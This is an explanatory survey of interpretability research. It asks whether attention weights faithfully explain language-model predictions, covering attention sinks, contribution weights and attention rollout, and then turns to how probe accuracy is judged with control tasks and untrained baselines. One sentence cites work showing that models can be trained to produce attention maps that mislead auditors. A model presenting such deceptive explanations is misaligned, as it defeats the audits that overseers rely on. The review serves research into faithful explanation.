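On all four datasets, the simple classifier performed better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. It did much worse with the adversarial weights on every dataset except the anaemia notes, where those weights were closer to the BiLSTM's. Wiegreffe and Pinter reasonably concluded that learned attention weights are not arbitrary. The test shows that attention weights tend to be higher on words that are informative about the task. It doesn't show that the BiLSTM relied on those words, because a word can be useful to a second classifier without having determined the first model's prediction.

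The adversarial model was itself their fourth test. Instead of searching for new weights text by text, they trained a complete second model with the loss

difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention maps

where a larger λ rewards more unusual maps. This was harder than Jain and Wallace's search. At a given distance from the original maps, the predictions changed more, and Wiegreffe and Pinter called the earlier results a considerable exaggeration. Yet on IMDb they still obtained a model with a mean JSD of 0.615 from the original maps, close to the maximum of 0.69, and an F1 score of 0.905, about the same as the original's 0.902. These are the maps that scored only 0.700 with the simple classifier. A BiLSTM can thus judge reviews well while its attention falls on words that, taken one by one, are poor guides to the verdict. Its hidden states have presumably carried the useful information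 to those words. On the diabetes notes, the same setting of λ reduced the F1 score to 0.690, so the freedom to move attention depends on the task.

Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that such alternative attention maps exist, as Jain and Wallace had suspected, and that this should worry researchers who want attention to provide "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model. They maintained that attention could still be a plausible explanation, though its plausibility would need to be tested with people.

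Neither kind of altered map fully settles the question. Jain and Wallace kept the model fixed but gave it weights it would never have produced. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary produces its own weights, but it is a different model and may reach the same answers in a different way, so its existence does not prove that the first model's map is wrong. In their 2022 review of the dispute, *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues report that Jacovi and Goldberg traced the disagreement to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace's argument rests on the assumption that similar decisions should have similar explanations, while Wiegreffe and Pinter's is about what a whole model does.

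### Tasks that depend on attention

A third explanation for the conflicting results is that attention matters more in some tasks than in others. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) compared models that read a single text with models that read two texts or translate. Each model was trained once with learned attention and once with uniform attention. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, except for translation, which is scored with BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation.

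| Task | Learned attention | Uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 90.7 | 89.9 |
| News topics (AG News) | 96.4 | 96.3 |
| Natural language inference (SNLI) | 75.7 | 33.9 |
| Questions about news articles (CNN) | 63.4 | 32.6 |
| English–German translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | 20.9 |

Vashishth and colleagues argued that attention over a single text acts as a gate, a component that scales each hidden state up or down according to that text alone. When a task involves two texts, such as a passage and a question, the weights on one depend on the other. They concluded that attention reflects a model's reasoning in tasks with two texts but not in single-text classification.

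The researchers also asked people whether the three words with the most attention were relevant to the prediction. People usually said they were, both for film reviews and for bAbI, a set of short stories with questions. When the researchers shuffled the weights, the model was still right on 84% of the reviews but only 24% of the bAbI questions. The words that people found relevant therefore mattered much more to the model's success on bAbI than on the reviews.

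These results show that some models need their attention weights, but the large drops have a partly mechanical cause. In the basic inference model, the second sentence influences the prediction only through the weights it gives to the words of the first. Uniform weights remove that influence completely, and accuracy falls to 33.9%, about what guessing among three labels would give. A model cut off from half of its input will fail whether or not its weights had ranked the words well. Jain and Wallace's correlations also count against a simple division between tasks, because attention can be essential to a task and still rank words quite differently from gradients. The mean τ between attention weights and gradients was 0.36 to 0.42 on SNLI, about the same as on IMDb, and only 0.20 on the CNN questions.

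Even in classification, where a model can learn to do without attention, a model trained with attention can still depend on the weights it learned. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled those weights in a trained model, accuracy fell by 5.1 points on IMDb and 7.8 on Yelp reviews.

### Why use attention when other methods exist?

Bastings and Filippova thought that much of the dispute overlooked an obvious alternative, saliency methods. This family of attribution methods, which includes gradients and leave-one-out scores, is designed to identify the input words most relevant to a prediction. The researchers mostly wanted to identify these words too, and mostly as developers, who need faithful explanations more than plausible ones. Saliency methods usually follow the whole computation from the input words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one step in the middle. Bastings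 and Filippova found it ironic that researchers judged attention by comparing it with gradients when they could have used the gradients directly.

Convenience is also a weak reason to use attention weights. They are available as soon as the model has run, but computing a gradient takes only one line of code and one backward pass through the network. Bastings and Filippova add that Ding and co-workers found saliency methods better than attention at matching words with their translations, even though translation is where researchers first used attention maps to inspect a model.

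Their argument is persuasive for the purpose they describe, but it depends on saliency methods being good enough, and they acknowledge that these methods also have limitations. They accept other uses of attention, such as studying what individual heads do or helping people complete a task faster. Bibal and colleagues reply that attention is already part of the model, so it would be useful if it could serve as an explanation without an extra tool. They point to methods that train attention to match the words people consider important. This training can make attention maps more plausible, but someone still has to test whether the maps are faithful.

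The problem is more serious for audits, because developers can train models to produce attention maps that mislead people about which words the predictions depend on. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed this for models including BERT.

### What the dispute settled

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that the debate did not settle whether attention is interpretable, and that theory does not definitively support either side. This is fair for the general question, but the experiments did answer narrower ones. In recurrent classifiers, attention weights do not reliably rank words by their influence on a decision, but the ranking is far from random. It is more reliable when the model mixes little context into each word's vector.

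In 2019, both sides accepted that attention should agree with other measures of importance. According to Bibal and colleagues, Neely and co-workers later compared several of these measures, found only slight agreement among them, and concluded that agreement is a poor test. If two methods disagree, either or both may be wrong. This weakens the evidence from Jain and Wallace's correlations, but it hardly affects Serrano and Smith's removal experiments, which measured the effect on the model's decision. However, removing attention weights produces an average that may rarely occur in the model's normal operation, even after the rescaling.

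### From recurrent models to transformers

The numbers from these studies do not apply to transformers. A BiLSTM has one attention weight per word, whereas each of BERT-base's 144 heads has one for every pair of tokens. A 20-token sentence therefore has 57,600 weights, and a researcher has to decide how to combine them before highlighting any words. Serrano and Smith explicitly left open whether models with several heads would behave differently. In 2022, Bibal and colleagues could still name only a few studies of attention as explanation in such models.

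The finding that shuffling attention weights often changes little also does not hold for transformers. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled attention in BERT and in a translation transformer, one layer after another, performance fell substantially on all three kinds of task, including on film reviews. This is unsurprising, since tokens in a transformer exchange information only through attention. The drop shows that the computation depends on the weights, but not that a highly weighted word is the reason for the output.

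The problem of mixed context does carry over to transformers, and is probably worse there, because every layer mixes context again. The weights also leave out the size of the value vectors they multiply. Jain and Wallace's best case was a model in which each vector still belongs to one word, which is true of a transformer's first layer at most.

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) tried to predict how much less likely a model's answer would become if they removed parts of its input text. Averaging the attention weights over all heads gave poor predictions for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. They note that earlier work had found this average accurate for some models and very inaccurate for others. Individual heads differed greatly. When Phi-3.5-mini used a report of an American football game to answer a question about the shortest field goal,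 one head in layer 19 attended to the distances 27, 21 and 25, which appeared in the answer. Two other heads attended to apparently unrelated parts of the report.

Their method, AT2, therefore learns how far to trust each head:

score of a passage = Σ θₕ × (attention that head h gives to the passage)

where the sum runs over all heads in all layers. To find the coefficients θₕ, they took 2,000 training examples, removed random parts of each text 32 times and recorded how the probability of the answer changed. After this training, scoring a new answer requires no further removals. On Phi-3.5-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, AT2 consistently predicted the effects of removal better than gradients or average attention. It was about as accurate as methods that carry out many removals for every new answer.

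This result supports both sides of the old dispute. Attention weights contain enough information to predict which passages matter, as Wiegreffe and Pinter would have expected, but we cannot tell from the weights alone which heads to trust. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had to learn that by removing passages, so the evidence for the scores comes from those removals. They removed passages by preventing every head from attending to them, which is a sensible way to hide text from a transformer but may favour attention-based methods over gradient-based ones.

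Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested whether changing attention weights would improve a model's predictions. Earlier work had suggested that articles, prepositions and punctuation help a model keep track of context, so Dangal and Shakya raised the attention scores of these tokens in every head of four small models. Average attention to the tokens rose by 16% and 24% in the two models for which they give figures. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B and seemed to get worse in Llama-3.2-3B. In OPT-1.3B, the effects were mixed and roughly cancelled out.

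Dangal and Shakya concluded that these tokens contribute through the information in their vectors, not the amount of attention they receive. Their evidence is suggestive but limited, because they confirmed the increase in attention only over short distances and ran the Llama tests with two random seeds each. They also pushed all heads in the same direction, which is crude given how differently the heads in Phi-3.5-mini behaved. Still, the intervention shows that a token's average attention is a poor predictor of what would happen if the model attended to it more.

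*LLMs Explain't* (2026) observes that researchers still read attention weights as signs of importance. However, attention maps can show linguistically plausible patterns even when the underlying computation is of a different kind. For a single transformer prediction, a word with a high attention weight is best treated as a possible influence, to be tested by removing or changing the word.

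## Why can a token with high attention contribute little?

An attention head multiplies each token's value vector by its attention weight, so a token with a large weight can add very little if its value vector is short. In 2020, Kobayashi and co-workers proposed multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector it scales. According to *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), they found that frequent tokens with higher attention weights tend to have shorter value vectors, which partly offset the high weights.

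Length is not enough either, because value vectors can point in different directions and partly cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add direction as a third factor. If α is a token's attention weight, v its value vector after the head's output matrix, and o the output, then

contribution = α × (|v| / |o|) × cos(v, o)

where |v| and |o| are the lengths of the vectors. The cosine is 1 if v points in the same direction as the output, 0 if it is at right angles to it and −1 if it points the opposite way. The contributions add up to 1, as attention weights do, but a single contribution can be negative or greater than 1.

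Suppose a head gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to two tokens whose values are single numbers, 0.1 and 2. The output is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.48. The token with 80% of the attention supplies 0.08 of this, or 17%, and the other token supplies 83%. If the first value is −0.1 instead, the token with most of the attention lowers the output from 0.4 to 0.32, and the contributions are −25% and 125%.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured how well parts of the formula predict the full contribution in Llama-3.1-8B. For all tokens except the first, the attention weight alone explained 45% of the variation. Multiplying the weight by the relative length raised this to 58%, and multiplying it by the cosine instead raised it to 83%, so direction matters more than length for these tokens. For the first token, the attention weight explained only 8%.

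The formula measures only how far a token moves the output along the output's own direction. If two weighted value vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the output is (2, 0) and each token contributes 50%. Removing the second token leaves (1, 1). The 50% reflects the drop in the first component from 2 to 1, but not the change in the second from 0 to 1, which a later layer might respond to.

### Removing tokens from four models

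Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested whether contribution weights identify the tokens a model depends on, using Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. For each head, they ranked tokens by average contribution to the positions that follow, measured in four ways: attention weights alone, weights multiplied by length, the same product divided by the length of the output, and contribution weights. They then set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero, layer by layer, and measured the change in perplexity.

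On maths word problems, ranking tokens by contribution weight worked best in all four models and at every removal rate. Removing the highest-ranked tokens raised perplexity more than it did under any other ranking, and removing the lowest-ranked tokens raised it less. Ranking by attention weight alone worked worst. Adding length helped, and adding direction helped most. The results on educational web pages were similar, with a partial exception in DeepSeek-7B. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens across all layers at once instead of within each layer, the advantage shrank and the results became less stable.

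These tests left out attention sinks, the tokens that receive a lot of attention but seem to carry little content. Cunningham and Muça Cirone protected from removal every token whose vector pointed in almost the same direction as the start-of-text marker's (a cosine above 0.95). In a separate test without this protection, the sinks ranked highest by attention, and removing them made the models collapse immediately.

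By the usual definition of comprehensiveness, that collapse counts in favour of attention, since removing the tokens it ranked highest did the most damage. Cunningham and Muça Cirone conclude the opposite, that attention wrongly ranks structural tokens as important. Their reading makes sense if the aim is to find the words whose content matters. But then the main result applies only to those words, and a model may still need a token that has a low contribution weight.

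### What attention sinks do

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of sinks. It stresses that a token is a sink only if it receives high attention that is out of proportion to the information it provides. In Llama and other widely used language models, the first token receives more attention than any other in 98% of heads. Sinks also occur on separators in BERT and on background patches in models that process images.

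Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the first token received 63% of the attention on average but made only 24% of the contribution. They report 71% and 14% for Llama-3.1-8B, but they give the same figures for a 3-billion-parameter model, so one of the two pairs may be a copying error.

The most common explanation, which Clark and colleagues suggested for BERT's separators, is that a head attends to a sink when its function doesn't apply to the input. The head's weights must still add up to 1, but if most of the weight goes to a token with a very short value vector, the head adds almost nothing to the running vector. Su and colleagues review other explanations, in which sinks result from a few extremely large numbers in the model's vectors or act as a built-in constant in the attention calculation.

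In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that sinks absorb spare attention. They removed single heads from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and retested the models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Removing a head that attended mostly to the start marker had almost no effect on accuracy, whereas removing other heads sometimes lowered it.

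They then removed many such heads at once. Removing the 12.5% of heads with the strongest sinks lowered Gemma-3-4B's average accuracy on eight tests only from 64.8% to 64.1%. When they removed 25% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy fell from 67.3% to 63.1%, and perplexity on encyclopaedia text rose from 7.7 to 20.6. At least some of the heads in this larger group were therefore useful, or were backups for one another.

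Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that sinks do more than absorb unneeded attention. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's value vector points slightly away from those of the other tokens, with a cosine of about −0.2, while the other vectors have a cosine of about 0.2 with one another. When they gradually shrank the first token's value vector to zero in layers 2 to 30, perplexity rose steadily, which suggests that the vector affects the output.

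They suggest that the sink cancels out the combined effect of many small attention weights. The example with values of −0.1 and 2 shows how this could work. If the first token receives a share a of the attention, the output is −0.1a + 2(1 − a), or 2 − 2.1a, which is zero when a is about 0.95. At a = 1, the output is −0.1, so a head that gives the sink all its attention has an output further from zero than one that leaves about 5% for the other token. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, where head outputs were shortest when the sink received clearly less than all the attention.

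These findings don't necessarily conflict with those of Sok and colleagues, because the two groups removed different things. Removing a whole head removes both the sink's value vector and the small contributions it cancels, so little changes if their sum was close to zero. If only the sink's value vector is removed, the small contributions remain. The results are therefore compatible with a sink that actively keeps a head's output small. But the rise in perplexity doesn't prove that cancellation is the reason, because it could also come from giving the model a sink vector of length zero, which it never encountered in training.

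*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces how sinks arise in the smallest version of GPT-2. This model adds a vector to each token to mark its position. The first layer's feed-forward network turns the vector for position 1 into one with a few very large numbers. GPT-2 also adds a learned constant, called a bias, to every query. The bias matches the key that results from those large numbers, so every later token has a high attention score for position 1, whatever the text is about.

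Ran-Milo and colleagues checked each step by changing it and measuring the average attention to position 1 in 300 short texts:

| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to position 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Blank out the content of the first token | 0.561 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Skip the feed-forward networks | 0.283 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Disable the key parameters for the three largest numbers | 0.367 |
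| Disable the key parameters for three random numbers | 0.563 |

The sink depends on the position, not on the word that occupies it. Many newer models develop sinks without a query bias, and Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures must produce them in different ways. A researcher who wants to discount sinks in an attention map therefore has to identify them again in each model.

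### Different weights with the same output

Even if we know a head's value vectors and its exact output, we may not be able to work out its attention weights. If three tokens have values of 1, 2 and 3, weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 give an output of 2, but so do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The second token looks twice as important under the second set of weights, though the rest of the model receives the same output.

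Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, prove that this happens whenever a text is long enough. Suppose there are n tokens, and each value vector contains d numbers. A change to the weights, δ₁ to δₙ, leaves the output the same if

δ₁v₁ + δ₂v₂ + … + δₙvₙ = 0

Keeping the output the same gives d equations, one for each number in the output. The new weights must also add up to 1, so the changes must add up to zero, which gives one more equation. With n unknowns and d + 1 equations, there are at least n − d − 1 independent ways to change the weights. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a small enough change in any of these directions keeps all the weights positive. If n is greater than d + 1, infinitely many sets of valid weights produce the same output.

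BERT's heads have 64 dimensions, so in a text of 128 tokens there are at least 63 independent ways to change a head's attention weights without changing its output. Brunner and colleagues therefore split the weights into a part that cancels out and a part that affects the output, which they call effective attention. Effective attention was the same as ordinary attention in texts of up to 64 tokens, but the two became less similar as the texts got longer.

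Using effective attention also removed BERT's peak on separators in the middle layers and a peak on punctuation in layers 10 to 12. The loss of the separator peak fits the view that heads attend to separators as a way to have no effect. However, effective weights can be negative, so they are no longer shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that removes the ambiguity and keeps the weights as shares.

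The proof shows that two attention maps can differ greatly and still produce the same output, especially in long texts. It doesn't make a model's actual attention weights uncertain, since anyone who runs the model can read them directly. Many of the alternative weights may also be impossible for the head to compute. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts an alternative only if the head could obtain it from its own queries and keys, a condition similar to Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to attention maps altered by hand.

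### Following information through the layers

After the first layer, each input to an attention head is already a mixture of several words. Brunner and colleagues found that in BERT, a word's share in its own vector shrinks from layer to layer but usually remains the largest single share. Most of the added context comes from nearby words.

*Telling BERT's full story* compares attention with gradients at both levels, using texts of at most 64 tokens to avoid the ambiguity that Brunner and colleagues described. It first measures how strongly each head's output responds to small changes in each vector that enters the head. In 90% of heads, these scores had a correlation above 0.85 with the attention weights. The patterns no longer matched when the study traced each head's output back to the original words. Heads in the early layers mostly attended to earlier positions and heads in the late layers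 to later ones. But the influence of the original words was spread much more evenly from about layer 4 onwards, because the later positions already contained information from earlier ones.

The close agreement between gradients and attention weights inside a head is weaker support for attention weights as a measure of contribution than it looks. A token adds its attention weight times its value vector to the head's output, and the value vector is the token's incoming vector multiplied by a fixed matrix. If the attention weights stay the same, the gradient of the output with respect to the incoming vector is the attention weight times that matrix. The matrix is the same for every token, so the gradient doesn't depend on the length of the value vector. These gradients will therefore tend to agree with attention even when a token with a high weight contributes almost nothing because its value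 vector is short.

A popular way to combine the layers is attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020. It treats attention weights as the shares of information that pass from one position to another, and multiplies them along each path through the model. Rollout assumes that the output of the heads and the running vector to which it is added matter equally, so it uses

R = ½A + ½I

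for each layer, where A is the table of attention weights averaged over the heads and I is a table that keeps every token where it is. Multiplying the tables for all layers gives a score for each original word. For example, suppose that "saw" gives "man" a weight of 0.8 in layer 1, and "yesterday" gives "saw" a weight of 0.6 in layer 2. The path from "man" through "saw" to "yesterday" then counts for 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Rollout adds up all the paths between two words in this way.

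Rollout accounts for mixing, but it has the same problems as the attention weights it multiplies. It ignores the lengths and directions of the value vectors, so a sink can receive a high score in every layer. All its numbers are positive, so contributions can never cancel. It also leaves out the feed-forward networks. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* points out that nothing justifies rollout's assumption that attention and the residual connection contribute equally.

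That study proposes a method called Value Zeroing, which covers everything in a layer. To measure how much token i depends on token j, it sets the value vector of j to zero in all heads and calculates the layer's output for i again. The queries and keys stay the same, so the attention weights do too. The score is the cosine distance between the two outputs:

score(i, j) = 1 − cos(output for i, output for i without the value of j)

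The score depends on the lengths and directions of the value vectors, and also on the feed-forward network, because the calculation continues through the rest of the layer.

The study tested this on BERT using sentences with a blank whose correct answer depends on one other word. In "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", for example, "pictures" determines that the answer is "do". BERT filled in 96% of these blanks correctly, so it must have been using the determining words somehow. Raw attention weights identified those words less well than random scores did. Weights multiplied by the length of the value vector did much better, and Value Zeroing did best.

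To test whole predictions, the study compared each method's scores with leave-one-out scores, obtained by blanking out one word at a time. It used rollout to combine the scores from different layers. The table shows the rank correlations for the original BERT and for a version trained further on the task.

| Scores combined by rollout | Original BERT | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | 0.00 |
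| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Weights × length of value vector | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Value Zeroing is the best of these methods, but its correlation of about 0.3 is still low for identifying which word mattered in a particular sentence. Rollout may be part of the reason, since it can combine the layers' scores poorly even when each layer's scores are good. The test also assumes that blanking out a word reveals its importance, which critics of removal tests dispute.

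### Learning how far to trust each head

AT2 (Attribution with Attention), the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, sums each head's attention over the tokens of a passage, averages it over the tokens of the answer, and multiplies the result by a coefficient learned from the effects of removing passages. It doesn't trace information through the layers. The coefficients account for some of the differences in value vectors that plain averages ignore, but because each coefficient applies to a whole head, it can't correct for a particular token with an unusually short value vector.

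AT2 outperformed average attention and gradients on two tests. In one, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the five passages with the highest scores and measured how much less likely the answer became. In the other, they removed random sets of passages and checked whether the answer was more likely when the remaining passages had a higher total score.

AT2 also worked about as well when Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained its coefficients on a general set of instructions as when they trained them on the task in question. The coefficients could not transfer between models in the same way, because the useful heads were in different places. In Phi-3.5-mini, the largest coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers, while in Llama-3.1-8B they were spread across the model. Training takes roughly as much computation as running the model 64,000 times. After that, scoring an answer takes less than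 half as long as running the model once.

AT2 scores were also useful in a practical test on HotpotQA, where each question requires information from two passages mixed in with irrelevant ones. The model answered better when it was asked again with only the highest-scoring passages. This helped more than choosing passages by average attention or by a method that used 32 removals per question. The test is evidence that AT2 finds helpful passages, and it doesn't depend on how well the scores predict the effects of removals. However, it doesn't show how the model used those passages.

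### Attention patterns as predictors of behaviour

Researchers often interpret average attention without such training. Two studies from 2026 tested whether these averages predict what a model does. Dangal and Shakya had found that more attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation did not improve predictions. They also examined how attention falls with distance. We might expect a model that gives distant words less attention to have more trouble retrieving information from them.

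Dangal and Shakya gave models four invented facts about people with rare names, separated by filler text, and checked whether the right name ranked above the other three. Guessing would succeed in 25% of cases. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84% of cases and Llama-3.2-1B in 58.5%. We would expect OPT-1.3B to do better because its average attention falls more slowly with distance, but Dangal and Shakya present the result as the reverse of what attention would predict.

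A better counterexample in their data is that both models did better as the distance grew, even though average attention falls with distance. At a distance of 10 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in only 36% of cases and Llama-3.2-1B in 35.5%. This result is also inconclusive, because the longer filler texts changed the spacing between the facts, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

In a clearer case, Rana (2026, *Semantic Gravity Wells*) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word, for instance by asking for the capital of France and forbidding "Paris". The model often used the word anyway. It attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of these failures, but also in 93% of the successes, so this attention pattern doesn't by itself explain the failures.

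The difference appeared in the outputs of the last few layers. For questions where the forbidden word was by far the most likely answer, Rana compared how much each part of the model raised or lowered that word's score before the final softmax. In the last layer, the feed-forward network raised it by 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes. Attention lowered it by 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes, even though the average attention weights on the instruction were almost identical. To test whether these layers mattered, Rana replaced their vectors with those from a run without the instruction. When the model had originally obeyed, this raised the probability of the forbidden word by up to 0.38, while the same change in early layers had no effect.

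Rana studied only one model, and averaging the weights over all heads may have hidden a few that attended differently when the model failed. Finding any such heads would require comparing individual heads in failures and successes.

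## What does a probe's accuracy show?

Unlike attention weights, a probe is separate from the model, so its accuracy depends on the classifier and its training data as well as on the model. Much of the work on separating these influences has used part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on.

### A probing experiment step by step

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) reports typical probing experiments on ELMo. Hewitt and Liang froze the model's parameters, ran it on 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank and collected the vector for each word at one layer. They labeled each vector with the word's part of speech, one of 45 in the treebank's annotations. They trained classifiers to predict the labels from the vectors and measured accuracy on sentences outside the training set.

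A linear probe calculates one score for each label:

scores = Wh + b

Here h is the word's vector, W is a matrix with one row per label, and b contains one constant per label. Softmax turns the scores, Wh + b, into probabilities, and training adjusts W and b to make the correct labels more probable. Suppose h is (1, 2), the row for "noun" is (2, 0), the row for "verb" is (0, 1.5) and both constants are zero. The scores are 2 for "noun" and 3 for "verb", so the probe gives "verb" a probability of 0.73.

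A small nonlinear probe, called a multilayer perceptron or MLP, adds a step in between:

scores = W₂ g(W₁h)

The function g replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the probe respond to combinations of features. For ELMo's vectors of 1,024 numbers, the linear probe has about 46,000 parameters, while an MLP with 1,000 numbers in its middle layer has more than a million.

### Reasons for a high score

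If a probe labels the part of speech of 97% of words correctly, the vectors may represent parts of speech in a form that is easy to read. But a large probe can also reach that accuracy by learning the task itself, if the vectors let it tell the words apart.

A probe that can tell which word a vector belongs to can predict the part of speech by memorizing which one that word usually has. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes identify the input token very well in the earliest layers and worst around the middle, with a partial recovery later. A grammar probe's accuracy may therefore differ between layers partly because words are easier to identify in some layers than in others.

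The probe may also rely on something that is only correlated with the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the example of word frequency, which is correlated with part of speech. Even if the probe detects the property itself, the model may never use that property, and only an intervention can test whether it does.

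### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by memorising words. They gave every word in the vocabulary a label, drawn at random in about the same proportions as the real parts of speech, and kept it the same in every sentence. For example, if "the" gets label 7, "dog" 21, "saw" 3 and "cat" 12, the labels for "The dog saw the cat" are 7, 21, 3, 7, 12.

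Nothing about "dog" helps to predict the label of "cat", so the probe has to identify each word from its vector and remember the label. It can do this in new sentences because the same words occur again, but it can only guess the labels of words that were missing from its training data. Selectivity compares the two tasks:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table shows Hewitt and Liang's results for ELMo's first layer above the word vectors, in percent and percentage points.

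| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one middle layer of 1,000 numbers | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, two middle layers of 1,000 numbers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| MLP, one middle layer of 10 numbers | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLPs were barely more accurate than the linear probe on real parts of speech but much better at learning arbitrary labels. Reducing the middle layer to 10 numbers barely lowered accuracy and made the probe far more selective. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes, randomly sets some of a probe's numbers to zero during training. It did not reliably make probes more selective.

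Simple probes were not always sufficient. On the task of finding the word that governs each word in a sentence, a simple probe reached 89.0% accuracy with a selectivity of 6.6. An MLP reached 92.3%, but its selectivity was −0.7, meaning it was slightly more accurate on the control task than on the real one. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the simpler probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax, and that an MLP may be the better choice for such tasks.

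Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from easier access to word identity rather than a better representation of parts of speech.

Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised labels, but not that it did so on the real task. Liu and colleagues' probe on context-free word vectors was much less accurate on the same treebank, so memorising each word's usual label is unlikely to explain a score of 97.3%. A probe could do better than the context-free one by also memorising combinations of neighbouring words.

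### Untrained models

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found evidence of this kind of memorisation by probing an untrained recurrent network with random parameters. When trained on all the labelled sentences, an MLP probe on this network was only 3 percentage points less accurate at identifying parts of speech than the same probe on the best trained model. It was 8 points less accurate on a harder task, which used 1,327 labels for the ways words combine.

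Probes can score this high on an untrained network with random weights because different words in different contexts still produce different vectors, and a probe with enough examples can memorise which vectors go with which labels. When Zhang and Bowman trained the probes on only 1% of the sentences, the untrained network scored lower than every trained model on both tasks. It also scored lower than a rule that gives each word its most common label.

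They then trained probes to identify a word's neighbours from its vector. Probes on the untrained network did better than those on any of the trained ones. The trained models' advantage on grammar therefore can't come from keeping a better record of the surrounding words, so it is good evidence that training organised the vectors in a way that reflects grammar.

Researchers still compare probes on trained and untrained models. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) trained probes to decode artificial signals added to the vectors of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. The probes' accuracy was 18.3% before the model had any training and 76.9% after it had trained on 8.4 billion tokens. When the signal was twice as strong, accuracy before training was already 30.5%. Without the untrained model, researchers couldn't tell how much of a probe's accuracy came from the model's training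 and how much from the strength of the signal.

### When the two checks disagree

Researchers can check a probe's accuracy against a control task, which replaces the labels, or an untrained baseline, which replaces the model. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) found that these two checks can rank probes in opposite orders.

They compared ordinary probes on GPT-2 with a method that has no separate classifier. In this method, GPT-2 receives a sentence and one of its words as text and predicts the label as the next token. Only the 200 vectors placed before the text are trained, and they act as a learned instruction. The table shows accuracy in percent.

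| Probe | Parts of speech, trained GPT-2 | Control task, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Parts of speech, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 |
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 |

Prompting is the least selective probing method on the control task. But it learns the least by itself when tested on a GPT-2 with random parameters, where it did hardly better than always choosing the most common label, which gives 12.6% accuracy.

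Li and colleagues traced the conflict to the assumption that success on arbitrary labels can only come from the probe. When they repeated the control task on the random GPT-2, the MLP's accuracy fell from 69.6% to 45.7% and the linear probe's from 48.8% to 35.8%. The probes had the same design in both cases, so the difference must come from the representations. Accuracy on a control task therefore also depends on how easily a probe can identify words from their representations, and Li and colleagues considered the ranking by selectivity misleading.

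Li and colleagues are right about what control tasks measure, but the random model may not be a fair test of prompting either. An ordinary probe still works on a random model, but prompting relies on GPT-2's own layers to produce the answer, so random parameters may disable the method itself. Li and colleagues mention a similar explanation, that noise in the random model prevents the learned instruction from working. In the trained GPT-2, prompting did learn arbitrary labels for about three quarters of the words. Neither the control task nor the random model alone can establish which kind of probe is better.

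### Can a model add information to a sentence?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, questioned the aim of these experiments. If researchers want to know how much a representation R reveals about a label T, they argued, the natural measure is mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

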